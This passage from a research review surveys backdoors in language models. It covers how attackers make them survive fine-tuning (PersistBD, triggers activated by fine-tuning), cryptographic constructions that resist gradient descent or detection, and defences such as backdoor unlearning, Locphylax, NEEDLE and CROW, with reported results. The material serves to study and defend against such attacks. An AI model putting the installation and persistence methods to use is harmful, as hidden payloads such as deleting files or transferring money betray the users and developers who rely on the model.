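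In the 1.5B model, the backdoor survived better when the second round of training included the poisoned task, film reviews. When the researchers left reviews out, the model's accuracy on them fell to 81% and the ASR fell to 67%. With reviews mixed in, accuracy was 88% and the ASR stayed at 100%. Freezing part of the model preserved both the reviews task and the backdoor, but the model then solved only 9.8% of the programming problems, compared with about 46% under full training. A customer who tries to preserve a model's existing abilities may therefore also preserve the backdoor.

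### Training the backdoor to last

Zhan and colleagues keep the trigger fixed and change the weights instead. Their method, PersistBD, trains a low-rank adapter on top of a model that already has a backdoor. The adapter is meant to make the payload more certain, make benign training reinforce the backdoor, and preserve normal behaviour on clean inputs.

To make benign training reinforce the backdoor, the attacker has to know roughly what the customer's training will do. They don't have the customer's data, so they use their own benign tasks from the same field. While training the adapter, they calculate how well the model would perform these tasks if its weights shifted slightly in the direction that strengthens the backdoor, and they adjust the adapter to improve that result. Learning the tasks then also strengthens the backdoor. The attacker merges the adapter into the weights before release,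 so the customer receives what looks like an ordinary model.

| ASR on 100 triggered inputs | 3B model | 7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training: unmodified | 8% | 20% | 7% |
| After supervised training: PersistBD | 21% | 74% | 37% |
| After reinforcement learning: unmodified | 7% | 20% | 8% |
| After reinforcement learning: PersistBD | 22% | 76% | 36% |

PersistBD helped in all three models, but by very different amounts. When the trigger appeared at the first possible point in the agent's work, the final rate on the 7B model was 42% with PersistBD and 2% with the unmodified backdoor. With the trigger at the same point, the rates on the 3B model were 1% and 0%, which is no measurable gain.

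Backdoor strength and gradient compatibility both rose in every model after PersistBD, and compatibility changed from negative to positive. But these measures don't explain the differences in attack success rate between models after supervised training. The 30B model had the highest strength (16.1) and compatibility (+0.024) after PersistBD, but its attack success rate after supervised training was half that of the 7B model, which had a strength of 14.3 and a compatibility of +0.016.

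Zhan and colleagues also removed each part of the training objective, one at a time, on the 7B model. Without the part that makes the payload more certain, the ASR after supervised training was only 5%. Without the part about benign training, the released model produced the payload on 99% of clean inputs, and the behaviour disappeared entirely within the customer's first pass through the data. Without the part that preserves normal behaviour, the false triggering rate was 87%, and the behaviour again disappeared entirely within the first pass. This is probably because clean training corrects whatever the model does wrong on clean inputs, and a backdoor that appears only with its trigger leaves much less to correct.

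Even the complete method left signs that a customer could notice before fine-tuning. The released 7B model produced the payload on 5% of clean inputs and solved 1.0% of the benchmark's software tasks, compared with 4.3% for the model with the unmodified backdoor. These signs faded during the customer's training, so the best time to inspect such a model is when it arrives. Both versions ended up solving 9% of the tasks, and the payload never appeared on the 100 clean test inputs during reinforcement learning.

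An attacker can also combine the two methods. In an earlier experiment with partly overlapping data, the 7B model's attack success rate after supervised training was 40% with the unmodified backdoor, 52% with a P-Trojan trigger, 80% with PersistBD and 100% with both. Zhan and colleagues did not repeat the combined test on fully separated data. The optimised trigger was a jumble of Chinese characters and English fragments, which a programmer would be more likely to notice in a code comment than the original trigger.

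### Removers that the experiments left out

These results apply to customers who don't know about the backdoor and continue training the model normally. The P-Trojan researchers reversed the order of the two training rounds, used a finer-grained version of the film review task, and poisoned a mathematics task instead of film reviews, and the ASR never fell below 98%. Zhan and colleagues used supervised training and reinforcement learning on software tasks.

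Neither study included someone trying to find and remove a backdoor. Such a person could prune parts of the model, remove a suspicious direction from its internal activity, or train it on examples that contradict a suspected payload. Training aimed at the payload weakened Souly and colleagues' German backdoor with far fewer examples than general training would probably need. A customer who noticed P-Trojan's unexplained refusals could try the same kind of training.

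Zhan and colleagues almost eliminated the unmodified 7B backdoor by continuing to train on new task records, but they did not try this on the PersistBD version. It is therefore unclear whether PersistBD makes a backdoor resistant to continued training on new records, or only to repeated training on the same 5,000 records.

A customer may also be able to block the trigger without removing the backdoor. An existing detector that monitors a model's internal activity flagged 99% of inputs containing a P-Trojan trigger, but it also flagged 10% of clean inputs.

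### When fine-tuning is the trigger

An installer can also design a model to misbehave after someone fine-tunes it. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) built models that behaved normally when released and became harmful after users fine-tuned them on harmless data. In the basic version, a change to the weights activates the harmful behaviour, so this is not a backdoor with an input trigger. In a variant, the harmful behaviour also required a keyword in the prompt, so the user's fine-tuning activated a true backdoor.

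To prepare such a model, the attacker repeatedly simulates a short round of fine-tuning on general instructions and measures how harmful the resulting model is. The attacker then adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated round produces a more harmful model, while a second part of the objective keeps the original model's behaviour normal. A third part adds random noise to the weights and rewards harmful behaviour in the noisy model too, to approximate kinds of fine-tuning that the attacker can't predict.

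In one experiment, the harmful behaviour was advertising a fast-food brand by mentioning it in answers to unrelated questions. In another, it was complying with harmful requests.

| User's training data | Phi-2: advertising | Llama, 3B: harmful compliance | Unmodified Llama, 3B: harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| General instructions | 0.6% | 55.5% | 11.0% |
| Programming | 47.2% | 89.9% | 42.7% |
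| Mathematics | 65.3% | 94.7% | 24.2% |
| Medical questions | 43.8% | 92.1% | 22.5% |

The last column gives results for an unmodified model, because harmless fine-tuning weakens that model's refusals too. Fine-tuning on programming data raised its rate of harmful compliance from 4.4% to 42.7%, so only about half of the prepared model's 89.9% is due to the attack.

The advertising behaviour failed after training on general instructions, because they teach the model to give ordinary answers to ordinary questions. But a user who trains a model for mathematics and then tests only its mathematics would probably miss the advertising. The preparation also lowered Phi-2's score on a test of science questions to 66.5, compared with 76.3 for a clean model that had similar instruction training.

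The models were small, with at most about three billion parameters, but the result still complicates using fine-tuning as a precaution. Someone who fine-tunes a suspicious model to clean it could activate a different behaviour, and miss it by testing only for the one they suspected. Safety testing therefore has to cover the fine-tuned model as well as the released one.

### A network that gradient descent cannot change

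All these experiments leave open the possibility that more training, or different training, would have worked. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove a result that holds for any amount of training. Let w be the list of all the weights in a network and ℓ the loss that the customer's training minimises. They define the network as persistent for ℓ if

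> ∇ℓ(w) = 0

Here ∇ℓ(w) is the gradient of the loss at the current weights. A training step moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so a gradient of zero leaves them unchanged. Every later step starts from the same weights, so it doesn't change them either.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network N into a network N′ that gives the same output for every input and is persistent for every loss. N′ has one more layer than N and is about three times as large. The construction is simple:

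1. Make three identical copies of N and give all of them the same input. Each copy outputs 0 or 1.
2. Add a final unit that outputs 1 if the three outputs add up to at least 3/2, and 0 otherwise. It therefore outputs whatever at least two of the copies output.

Each entry of the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay the same, and no single weight inside the three copies can change the output of N′. Suppose all three copies output 1, and a change to one weight makes the first copy output 0. The sum falls from 3 to 2, which is still above 3/2, so N′ still outputs 1. If all the copies output 0 and one switches to 1, the sum is only 1, so N′ still outputs 0.

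Small changes to the final unit's weights also leave its output unchanged. The copies always agree, so their sum is either 0 or 3, and any threshold between those numbers gives the same output. Each copy's output has a weight of 1 in the sum, and changing one of these weights to any number above −1/2 also makes no difference. So every entry of the output's gradient is zero. The loss depends on the weights only through the network's output, so its gradient is zero too.

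If N has a backdoor, so does N′, and gradient descent will never remove it. But gradient descent can't teach N′ anything else either, so a customer who tried to adapt N′ to a new task would see no improvement and quickly realise that something was wrong.

Another construction by Goldwasser and colleagues avoids this problem by protecting only the backdoor. It uses a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a given message, but anyone can check it with a public key. The attacker adds a signature checker alongside the original network. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the model produces the attacker's chosen output. Otherwise it produces the original network's output.

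Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature, so the customer's training data will not contain one. The checker therefore stays off throughout training, and with suitable units its weights have a gradient of zero. Training can change the rest of the network as usual but leaves the checker as it was. This is an extreme version of the selectivity that helped PersistBD, since clean training has nothing to correct.

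### Ways around the theorem

The definition of persistence covers only changes made by gradient descent, so it doesn't rule out removal by other means. The simplest is to edit the network directly. Someone who sees that N′ contains three identical copies of N can delete two of them and the final unit, which leaves the original N. Gradient descent then works as well as it did on N. Similarly, someone who finds a signature checker can remove it.

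Many ordinary training programs include a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero, which the definition doesn't allow for. The penalty depends on the weights and not on the network's output, so its gradient is not zero and the weights still move. Whether this would damage a backdoor depends on the network.

Adding random noise to all the weights at once might also remove the backdoor, because the proof only covers a change to one weight at a time. Noise could change the outputs of two of the copies on the same input, which would change the output of N′. It could also make the copies disagree, and then a single weight could decide the result and the proof would no longer apply. But the noise may damage normal behaviour as much as the backdoor, and the fine-tuning attack by Gloaguen and colleagues shows that an installer can prepare for noise.

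A remover could also train a fresh model on the old model's outputs. The new model doesn't use the old weights, so gradient descent doesn't need to be able to change them. Whether the new model learns the backdoor depends on whether the prompts used to collect the outputs contain the trigger. If the trigger is a signature, the prompts would practically never contain it by chance, and the new model would have no examples of the payload to learn from. The new model might learn the backdoor along with everything else if the trigger is a common word or topic.

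The last resort is retraining from scratch, which removes anything that exists only in the old weights. This costs as much as building the original model, which most customers can't afford. If the backdoor came from poisoned documents in the training data, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, retraining on the same data would install it again.

### Undetectable backdoors can still be removable

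The network made of three copies resists gradient descent, but anyone who looks at its structure can see what is unusual about it. By contrast, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs a backdoor that is almost impossible to detect, even for someone with every weight and unlimited computing power, but its theorem does not show that the backdoor is hard to remove.

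Their networks begin with a layer that compresses a list of n numbers into a shorter list of m numbers by multiplying it by a grid of random numbers, A, with fewer rows than columns. An honest developer draws the entries of A at random and leaves them unchanged during training. A dishonest developer first chooses a secret list z of 1s and −1s, then draws each row of A at random, but so that multiplying the row by z gives almost exactly zero.

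In an invented example, the row is (0.9, 1.1, −0.3, −0.5) and the secret list z is (1, −1, 1, −1). Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.9 − 1.1 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0. For the input (2, 5, 1, 3), the row gives 1.8 + 5.5 − 0.3 − 1.5 = 5.5. Adding z changes the input to (3, 4, 2, 2), for which the row also gives 2.7 + 4.4 − 0.6 − 1.0 = 5.5. The later layers receive the same number for both inputs, so their outputs are the same too.

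The dishonest developer can therefore add z to any input and get almost the same output. Others cannot feasibly find pairs of different inputs whose outputs match nearly as closely, if certain problems underlying modern cryptography are as hard as experts believe. This power is narrower than choosing the model's answer, but it could get a forbidden image past a filter if the filter treats the image like a permitted one.

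The rows in the dishonest network look random because a large random grid almost always has some lists like z, though these are very hard to find. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best possible test for the backdoor beats guessing by no more than about √(m/n). This limit is about 10% if the layer compresses its input a hundredfold, and about 1% if ten-thousandfold.

A rough calculation suggests that a remover could still destroy this backdoor without finding it. With hundredfold compression, multiplying A by z gives numbers about 2<sup>−100</sup> times the usual size, meaning the size an arbitrary list of the same kind would give. Without the secret, the best known efficient method gets down to about a tenth of the usual size. If the remover adds random noise to every entry of A, a tenth as large as the entries, multiplying the noise by z also gives about a tenth of the usual size, so the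 developer's matches are no longer much better than anyone else's. The noise also changes the first layer's response to ordinary inputs by about a tenth, which could reduce accuracy. Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem covers the network as its developer trained it, without such later changes.

Goldwasser and colleagues had already described a similar undetectable backdoor in 2022, for networks with a single hidden layer of random features. No efficient test can find it in the weights, assuming that similar cryptographic problems are hard to solve. They left open whether such a backdoor could also survive gradient descent.

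### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If some backdoors are undetectable, defences that rely on detecting them will sometimes fail. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a backdoor can sometimes be removed without first being detected. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The method relies on a mathematical relationship between the right answers to different questions. In an invented example, the correct price of an order is three times its first quantity plus twice its second. A company has a model that calculates prices and is almost always right, but an attacker has secretly made it give a false price for the order (7, 4). To price that order without asking the model about it directly, the company picks a random order, such as (5, 1), and adds it to the real one to get (12,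 5). The model gives a price of 46 for (12, 5) and 17 for (5, 1). The company subtracts the second from the first and gets 29, the correct price of (7, 4).

The attacker can corrupt only a small share of possible orders, or the model would fail an ordinary accuracy test. If that share is 1%, the chance that at least one of the two random-looking questions involves a corrupted order is at most 2%. The company can repeat the calculation with other random orders and discard the occasional result that disagrees with the rest. The full method is more complicated because the questions must resemble the inputs on which the model is known to be accurate.

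Earlier defences also used random questions, but chose them close to the suspicious input and averaged the answers. The 2022 paper analyses a defence of this kind, which works if the random changes are much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. An attacker who knows the size of the random changes can therefore use a bigger change to activate it. Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that an attacker can also corrupt every input in the neighbourhood of a target without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. Questions spread over the whole range of normal inputs avoid that neighbourhood.

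Goldwasser and colleagues count a removal procedure as successful if it gives essentially the same results whether or not the original model had a backdoor, and if those results are accurate on average, though not necessarily for every input. The definition makes no assumptions about how the attacker built the model, and the remover only needs to query the model, without access to its weights.

The procedure produces an entire clean model for some tasks and one clean answer at a time for others, as in the pricing example. Producing clean answers one at a time leaves the backdoor in the original weights, so it protects users of a service but not someone who downloads the model.

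### Whether the theorems reach language models

| Source | Guarantee | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Gradient descent never changes the network | Networks with outputs of 0 or 1, in three copies |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Nobody can feasibly find the backdoor by asking questions | Any classifier, with a signature checker added |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | No efficient test can find the backdoor in the weights | Certain networks with one hidden layer of random features |
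| Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026 | Even unlimited computing power barely helps to detect the backdoor | Deep networks with a random, compressing first layer, whole-number inputs, and later layers that roughly preserve distances |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024 | The remover gets clean results without detecting the backdoor | Tasks whose true answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain simple yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees |

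None of these theorems covers the language models that people use. The persistence theorem is worded to cover "every" neural network, but its proof uses units that switch between 0 and 1. Language models use units with graded outputs, because gradient descent needs small changes in the weights to have small effects. Bogdanov and colleagues require discrete inputs, which text provides, but they also require a first layer that stays random, and a language model normally learns its first layer during training.

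The removal theorem faces a different obstacle because it requires a rule for calculating the right answer to one question from the right answers to random others, and no such rule is obvious for requests written in ordinary language. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some assumption about the task is unavoidable. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day work on real systems.

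One earlier theorem does include language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as an extension of the 2022 work that hides the backdoor with obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program so it still works but nobody can understand it. They consider the theorem far from practical because obfuscation is extremely inefficient. The theorem also requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs, and no ordinary language model does.

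## Can someone who does not know the trigger remove it?

None of the proofs gives the owner of a language model a way to clean it, so removal depends on training and editing methods that researchers have tested only by experiment. Some need the trigger or an estimate of it. Others need only the model's weights and ordinary examples, and several of these work surprisingly well.

### Removal with a known trigger

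Someone who knows the trigger can insert it into ordinary inputs and train the model to respond as if it were not there. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues did this with general web text, inserting the trigger after the first 25 to 50 words of a document and leaving the rest unchanged. The model had learned to switch to French, for example, after three unusual words, and the new examples taught it to continue in English. Only 1% of the documents contained the trigger, and 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens, were enough to suppress the backdoor.

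The one-step calculation shows why such examples work much better than ordinary training data. The examples contain the trigger, so making the normal continuation more likely takes probability away from the payload. The two gradients therefore oppose each other at every step until the payload is gone.

Knowing the trigger is not always enough to remove the behaviour. Kim and colleagues tested this kind of training, called overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT), on two four-billion-parameter models. The trigger, either a nonsense word or a sentence giving the year, made the model produce an insult, a refusal, or a line containing a secret key in the middle of a program. To remove the behaviour, they trained the models on general instructions from a public collection, adding the trigger to the instructions but keeping the normal answers.

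| ASR after OSFT | Gemma: word | Gemma: year | Qwen: word | Qwen: year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Refusal | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Key in a program | 84% | 91.5% | 85.5% | 90% |

The likely reason for the result in the bottom row is that the key appears only when the prompt contains the trigger and also asks for code. During installation, the researchers had trained the model to answer normally when the trigger came with any other request, so training it on general instructions with the trigger added taught it little new. To remove such a backdoor, someone needs to know the whole condition that activates it, including the type of request as well as the trigger string.

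OSFT also made the models answer more harmful requests. The share they answered rose by 12 to 19 percentage points when OSFT was used on the refusal backdoors, and by 12 to 13 points when it was used on Gemma's two code backdoors. Training a model to stop giving one unwanted refusal could plausibly weaken its other refusals, but that wouldn't explain the increase for the code backdoors.

### Installing a second backdoor and unlearning it

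Someone who does not know the trigger can still try to remove the backdoor by installing a second one whose trigger they do know, as in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They then train the model to respond normally to the known trigger, hoping that this also removes the original backdoor.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues tested this procedure on agents built from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. The agents managed files, email, calendars and bank accounts. The triggers were the user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request, and a formal writing style. The payloads included deleting a directory, changing a password and transferring money. The researchers also trained the agents to write a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", before carrying out the payload. This let them measure separately whether an agent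 recognised the trigger and whether it acted on it.

They ran 115 experiments in which A and B had different triggers and different payloads, since a remover would not know A's trigger or payload. B failed to install in 15 of them. The other 100 had the following results before any unlearning.

| Result of installing B | Experiments | What A's trigger now does |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | Original payload on fewer than 5% of inputs, and A's phrase mostly gone |
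| Rerouted | 19 | Original payload on at most 5% of inputs, but the agent still writes the phrase |
| Partial | 10 | Original payload weakened but still present |
| Persisted | 15 | Original payload on at least half of inputs |

The 56% erasure rate is therefore a share of the 100 experiments in which B installed properly. Across all 115 experiments, it would be 49%. The 56% figure is fairer, because a remover can see that their own backdoor has failed and try again. If success only requires that the original payload no longer appears, installing B succeeded in 75 of the 100 experiments.

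In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, A's trigger set off B's payload on at least half of inputs. This was more common when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. Agents wrote the same phrase for every trigger of a given type, so training on B probably changed what followed the phrase for A too. A never persisted when the types matched, so a remover who can guess the trigger's type has an advantage even without guessing the trigger itself. Rerouting is also less of a problem in practice, because a real remover would give B a harmless payload.

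The extra training, rather than B, may have caused some of the erasure, since ordinary fine-tuning alone weakened the backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' agents.

Huang and colleagues then unlearned B in one of two ways. They trained some agents to ignore B's trigger and do the user's task, and A's payload rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. They trained others to acknowledge the trigger, decline the malicious action and continue with the task, and the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. These figures probably make unlearning look more effective than it is, because the runs over-represent cases where installing B had already weakened A. Across the runs that trained agents to ignore the trigger, success on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points.

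A model can still recognise a trigger after it stops carrying out the payload. In the three models where the researchers checked this, agents trained to acknowledge B's trigger still wrote its phrase every time but no longer carried out its payload. The researchers had trained them to do exactly this, so the result shows only that a model can recognise a trigger without carrying out the payload. Stronger evidence comes from a single illustrative case, an agent that had stopped responding to A. The researchers examined it with a method that translates the activity at each layer of a model into the words it makes more likely. Words connected with A's trigger still appeared in the intermediate layers, although the agent behaved normally.

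### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker can install several backdoors in case one fails. When a model had two to four of them, installing B erased only 28 of the 78 original backdoors (36%). Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or partly weakened. In models where at least one original backdoor had survived the installation, unlearning B then brought 19 of 21 original payloads below 5%.

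Huang and colleagues also tested what happens when the remover has discovered one of the original triggers. After training against that backdoor alone, the payloads of 52 of the 60 others occurred less than 5% of the time. This included all 18 in models with three backdoors, 4 of 6 in models with two, and 30 of 36 in models with four. Removing the backdoor triggered by network addresses had the least effect on the others. In one model, a money transfer triggered by French still happened every time. Someone who finds and removes one backdoor therefore can't assume that the model has no others.

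The examples used to install a backdoor can also affect how easily it disappears. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived the installation of B, with attack success rates of 54% to 77%, and reinstalled the same triggers and payloads using example conversations written by a different model. Both versions worked on every triggered input at first, but installing B erased four of the five new ones. Five cases are too few to say which examples make a backdoor durable. Someone trying to remove a backdoor usually has no access to the examples used to install it anyway, so they can't tell whether it is a durable one.

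Installing B can also damage the agent's ordinary abilities. At the researchers' usual learning rate, two of the seven backdoors tested left the agent able to solve only 0% to 4% of ordinary tasks. Both higher and lower learning rates preserved much more ability, so someone trying to remove the behaviour would have to test several.

### Pulling the backdoors together

Installing a known backdoor may work better if the training also forces different triggers to share the same internal activity. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, built a method called Locphylax on this idea:

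1. Install two known backdoors with different triggers but the same harmless answer, "What can I say".
2. During this training, add a penalty for the distance between the activity that the two triggers produce in the model's last layer.
3. Train the model to give normal answers to both triggers.

The researchers noticed that a model tends to represent an unknown backdoor similarly to the new ones. In a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, they plotted the last-layer activity for clean inputs, inputs with the unknown trigger, and inputs with the two new triggers. The inputs with triggers clustered together, away from the clean inputs. They suggest that the harmless answer had overwritten the old payload, so correcting the model's response to the known triggers also corrected its response to the unknown one.

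Such plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so the distances in them are only suggestive. The researchers got more direct evidence by disabling attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use, one at a time. Before they added the new backdoors, the original one depended most on layer 18, where disabling a head reduced its success by 40% on average. Afterwards it depended most on layer 4, as the new backdoors did, and disabling a head there reduced its success by 94% on average.

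Researchers compared Locphylax with other methods on film reviews, using a word, a phrase and a long passage as triggers. One of the other methods, Fine-Mixing, blends the suspect model's weights with those of a clean earlier version.

| Average ASR over three triggers | Mistral, 7B | Llama, 8B | Qwen, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 96% | 95% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning on clean reviews | 41% | 90% | 90% |
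| Fine-Mixing | 19% | 27% | 9% |
| Locphylax | 6% | 3% | 4% |

Accuracy on clean reviews stayed at about 94% to 95% with Locphylax, and the average score on a general knowledge test went from 63.4% to 63.7%. Lin and colleagues report an improvement of 28% to 69% over existing methods, but Fine-Mixing is only about 14 percentage points behind on average in their results. Locphylax's main advantage over Fine-Mixing may be that it doesn't need a clean version of the model.

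The long trigger, a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, came from earlier research on backdoors that survive later training. After fine-tuning on clean reviews, the attack still succeeded 92% to 100% of the time in all three models, whereas Locphylax reduced this to between 1% and 8%. This is the best evidence so far that someone can remove a backdoor that survives fine-tuning without knowing its trigger. But whoever removed the backdoor had clean examples of the task the attacker had poisoned, which someone who downloads a general-purpose model may not have.

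Locphylax also worked on backdoors installed by reinforcement learning or by editing the weights directly. Afterwards, at most about 8% of triggered inputs still produced the payload. In another test, the payload was to begin with a refusal and then comply with the harmful request anyway. After Locphylax, none of the 26 test prompts produced it, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

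### Why removing one backdoor can weaken another

Bouger and colleagues tested when removing one backdoor also removes others. They installed eight backdoors in the same model, each triggered by three unusual words. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the tone positive or negative, two changed the text to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers then used the known-trigger training described above to remove one backdoor at a time, and tested the other seven.

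In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the Bob backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged. As a control, the researchers trained the model for just as long on the same kind of text without triggers. All eight backdoors survived, so ordinary forgetting does not explain why removing one backdoor suppressed another.

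Their explanation is that removal spreads when two backdoors require similar changes inside the model. To measure this for the French backdoor, they ran inputs containing the French trigger through the model before and after each removal. For every component of the model, they calculated how far its activity had moved, as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the old and new activity. The average movements of all the components form a shift profile. The distance between the profiles of two removals, i and j, is

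> distance = |d<sub>i,1</sub> − d<sub>j,1</sub>| + |d<sub>i,2</sub> − d<sub>j,2</sub>| + …

where d<sub>i,1</sub> is the average movement of component 1 during removal i, and so on. The researchers call this the Cross Activation Shift Distance. The table gives an invented example with three components, all measured on inputs with the French trigger.

| Backdoor removed | Shift profile | Distance from the French removal |
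|---|---|---|
| French | (0.5, 0.1, 0.3) | 0 |
| German | (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Bob | (0.1, 0.1, 0.0) | 0.4 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.7 |

Removing the German backdoor changes the model's activity on the French trigger in almost the same way as removing the French backdoor does, so it should weaken the French backdoor too. In the real Llama and Qwen models, the distance closely tracked the remaining attack success rate, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 (1 would mean that a greater distance always went with a higher rate). As a removal progressed, the other backdoor kept working at almost full strength until the distance fell below what looked like a threshold, and then it quickly stopped working.

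These correlations don't establish the cause. When a model stops switching to French, the activity that produced the French has to change, so any removal that suppresses the French backdoor would resemble the French removal, whatever the mechanism. The distance also compares only how far each component's activity moved, so two removals could have the same profile even if they moved the activity in different directions.

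Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence were the main exception. Removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected them in any of the models, so someone who unlearns a known language-switching backdoor could leave a fixed-sentence one fully working. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the other kinds, so it may be the better choice when deciding which known backdoor to remove.

Two features of the experiment could make the spread look stronger than it would be in practice. All eight triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so the model may have learned to ignore that pattern in general. The researchers also installed all eight backdoors together in the Llama and Qwen models, whereas a remover would add theirs to a model that already had the original backdoor. Their test on Gaperon, a family of French and English models, is closer to the real situation because its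 developers had put in the two language-switching backdoors during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues added the lower-case backdoor afterwards, and removing it from the version with eight billion parameters also weakened the two from pretraining.

### Editing the backdoor out of the weights

Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, takes a different approach and edits the weights directly. It requires the trigger, so they intend it to be used after a separate method has recovered the trigger from a suspect model. A mistake in the recovered trigger would carry over into the edit.

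A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to a running list of numbers. NEEDLE works on one layer at a time:

1. Take the difference between the average lists for triggered and ordinary prompts, remove whatever part of it lies along the ordinary average, and scale it to length 1. This gives the backdoor direction, b.
2. Do the same with refused and answered harmful requests to find the directions that control refusal. The method uses four of them.
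3. Edit the weights so that the layer can't add anything along b but adds the same amount as before along the refusal directions.
4. Move to the next layer and measure again, correcting any change in refusal that the earlier edits caused.

The third step is simple to calculate if there is only one refusal direction, r. Take the part of the backdoor direction that has nothing in common with refusal,

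> u = b − (r · b) r

and change each column w of the layer's output weights to

> new w = w − u (b · w)/(u · u)

Suppose the list has only two numbers, with b = (0.6, 0.8), r = (1, 0) and w = (2, 1). Then u is (0, 0.8), b · w is 2, and the new column is (2, 1 − 0.8 × 2/0.64) = (2, −1.5). Its product with b is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, so the layer no longer adds anything along the backdoor direction. Its product with r is still 2, so refusal is unchanged. Removing everything along b would instead give (0.8, −0.6), cutting the contribution to refusal from 2 to 0.8.

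The formula also shows that the method will have trouble when b points almost the same way as r, because u is then very short and dividing by u · u makes the edit very large. This happens when the payload is itself a refusal. Those backdoors were the hardest for NEEDLE to remove, with an attack success rate of up to 15.5% after the edit.

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four other methods, averaging the results over the six backdoors in each model. BD-VAX installs known backdoors in copies of the model and compares the resulting weight changes to find suspicious components. It then suppresses those components in the original model and fine-tunes that model. CROW penalises abrupt changes between layers. The loss of ability is relative to the backdoored model, so a negative figure is an improvement.

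| Gemma / Qwen | ASR | Loss of ability | Change in harmful answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.5% / 99.1% | | |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 69.3% / 65.4% | −0.8% / −2.0% | +1.4 / −2.4 |
| OSFT, with the trigger | 29.4% / 29.6% | −0.7% / −1.9% | +6.0 / +3.4 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% / 27.8% | −1.6% / −3.9% | +6.5 / +1.4 |
| CROW | 5.0% / 63.3% | 14.8% / 4.5% | +19.8 / +3.6 |
| NEEDLE, with the trigger | 1.7% / 5.0% | 0.5% / 0.7% | +4.0 / −3.7 |

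NEEDLE had the lowest attack success rate on both models, but the comparison favours it. BD-VAX, CROW and fine-tuning on clean data don't use the trigger. OSFT does, but it failed only on the code backdoors, where its training data was general instructions. NEEDLE found the direction of those backdoors using prompts that asked for code, so its data included examples of the payload, while OSFT's included few or none. OSFT might have done just as well if it had been run on triggered coding requests.

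On one of the insult backdoors in Gemma, removing the backdoor direction without preserving the refusal directions raised harmful answers by 14.0 points, compared with 5.8 for the full method, which preserves them. NEEDLE normally starts editing at layer 12. Editing every layer instead eliminated the same backdoor completely but reduced the model's ability by about 4%.

### Training against changes inside the model

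Adversarial training failed in *Sleeper Agents* because its search through prompts never found the real trigger. Latent adversarial training searches the model's internal activity instead. One part of the training looks for a small change δ to the activity that makes the model misbehave, and the other adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well in spite of it:

> choose the weights to minimise: the largest loss on the good answer, over all changes δ no larger than ε

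The limit ε stops the search from scrambling the activity. A trigger, whatever its wording, can affect the output only by changing the activity, so if the search covers that change, the training protects against the trigger even though nobody has found it. But a trigger may cause a change larger than ε, and raising ε makes it harder for the model to keep its normal abilities.

The search also needs a description of bad behaviour. Kim and colleagues describe one such method, BEEAR. It looks for changes to the model's representation of the input that produce unwanted responses, then trains the model to answer safely despite those changes. A search for harmful answers would probably miss a payload that looks harmless, such as an unusual line of code. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues included BEEAR in their comparisons, so its results can't be compared directly with those of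 NEEDLE or Locphylax.

CROW avoids having to describe the payload. It assumes that activity changes fairly smoothly from one layer to the next on normal inputs, while a trigger makes it turn abruptly. The method fine-tunes the model on clean examples with an added penalty:

> total loss = loss on clean examples + α × average over layers of (1 − cosine similarity with the next layer)

The factor α sets how strongly the training penalises abrupt changes in the direction of the activity between layers. CROW is one of the least demanding methods because it needs no trigger, payload or clean reference model, but it was also one of the least reliable in Kim and colleagues' tests. On Gemma, it almost eliminated the backdoors but reduced the model's ability by 14.8% and raised the rate of harmful answers by nearly 20 points. On Qwen, it did less damage but left an average attack success rate of 63%.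 The damage may occur because useful computation also requires the activity to change direction, and the penalty discourages these changes as well as those caused by a trigger. Kim and colleagues tested CROW as a competitor to their own method, so more careful tuning might give better results.

### Making the trigger irrelevant

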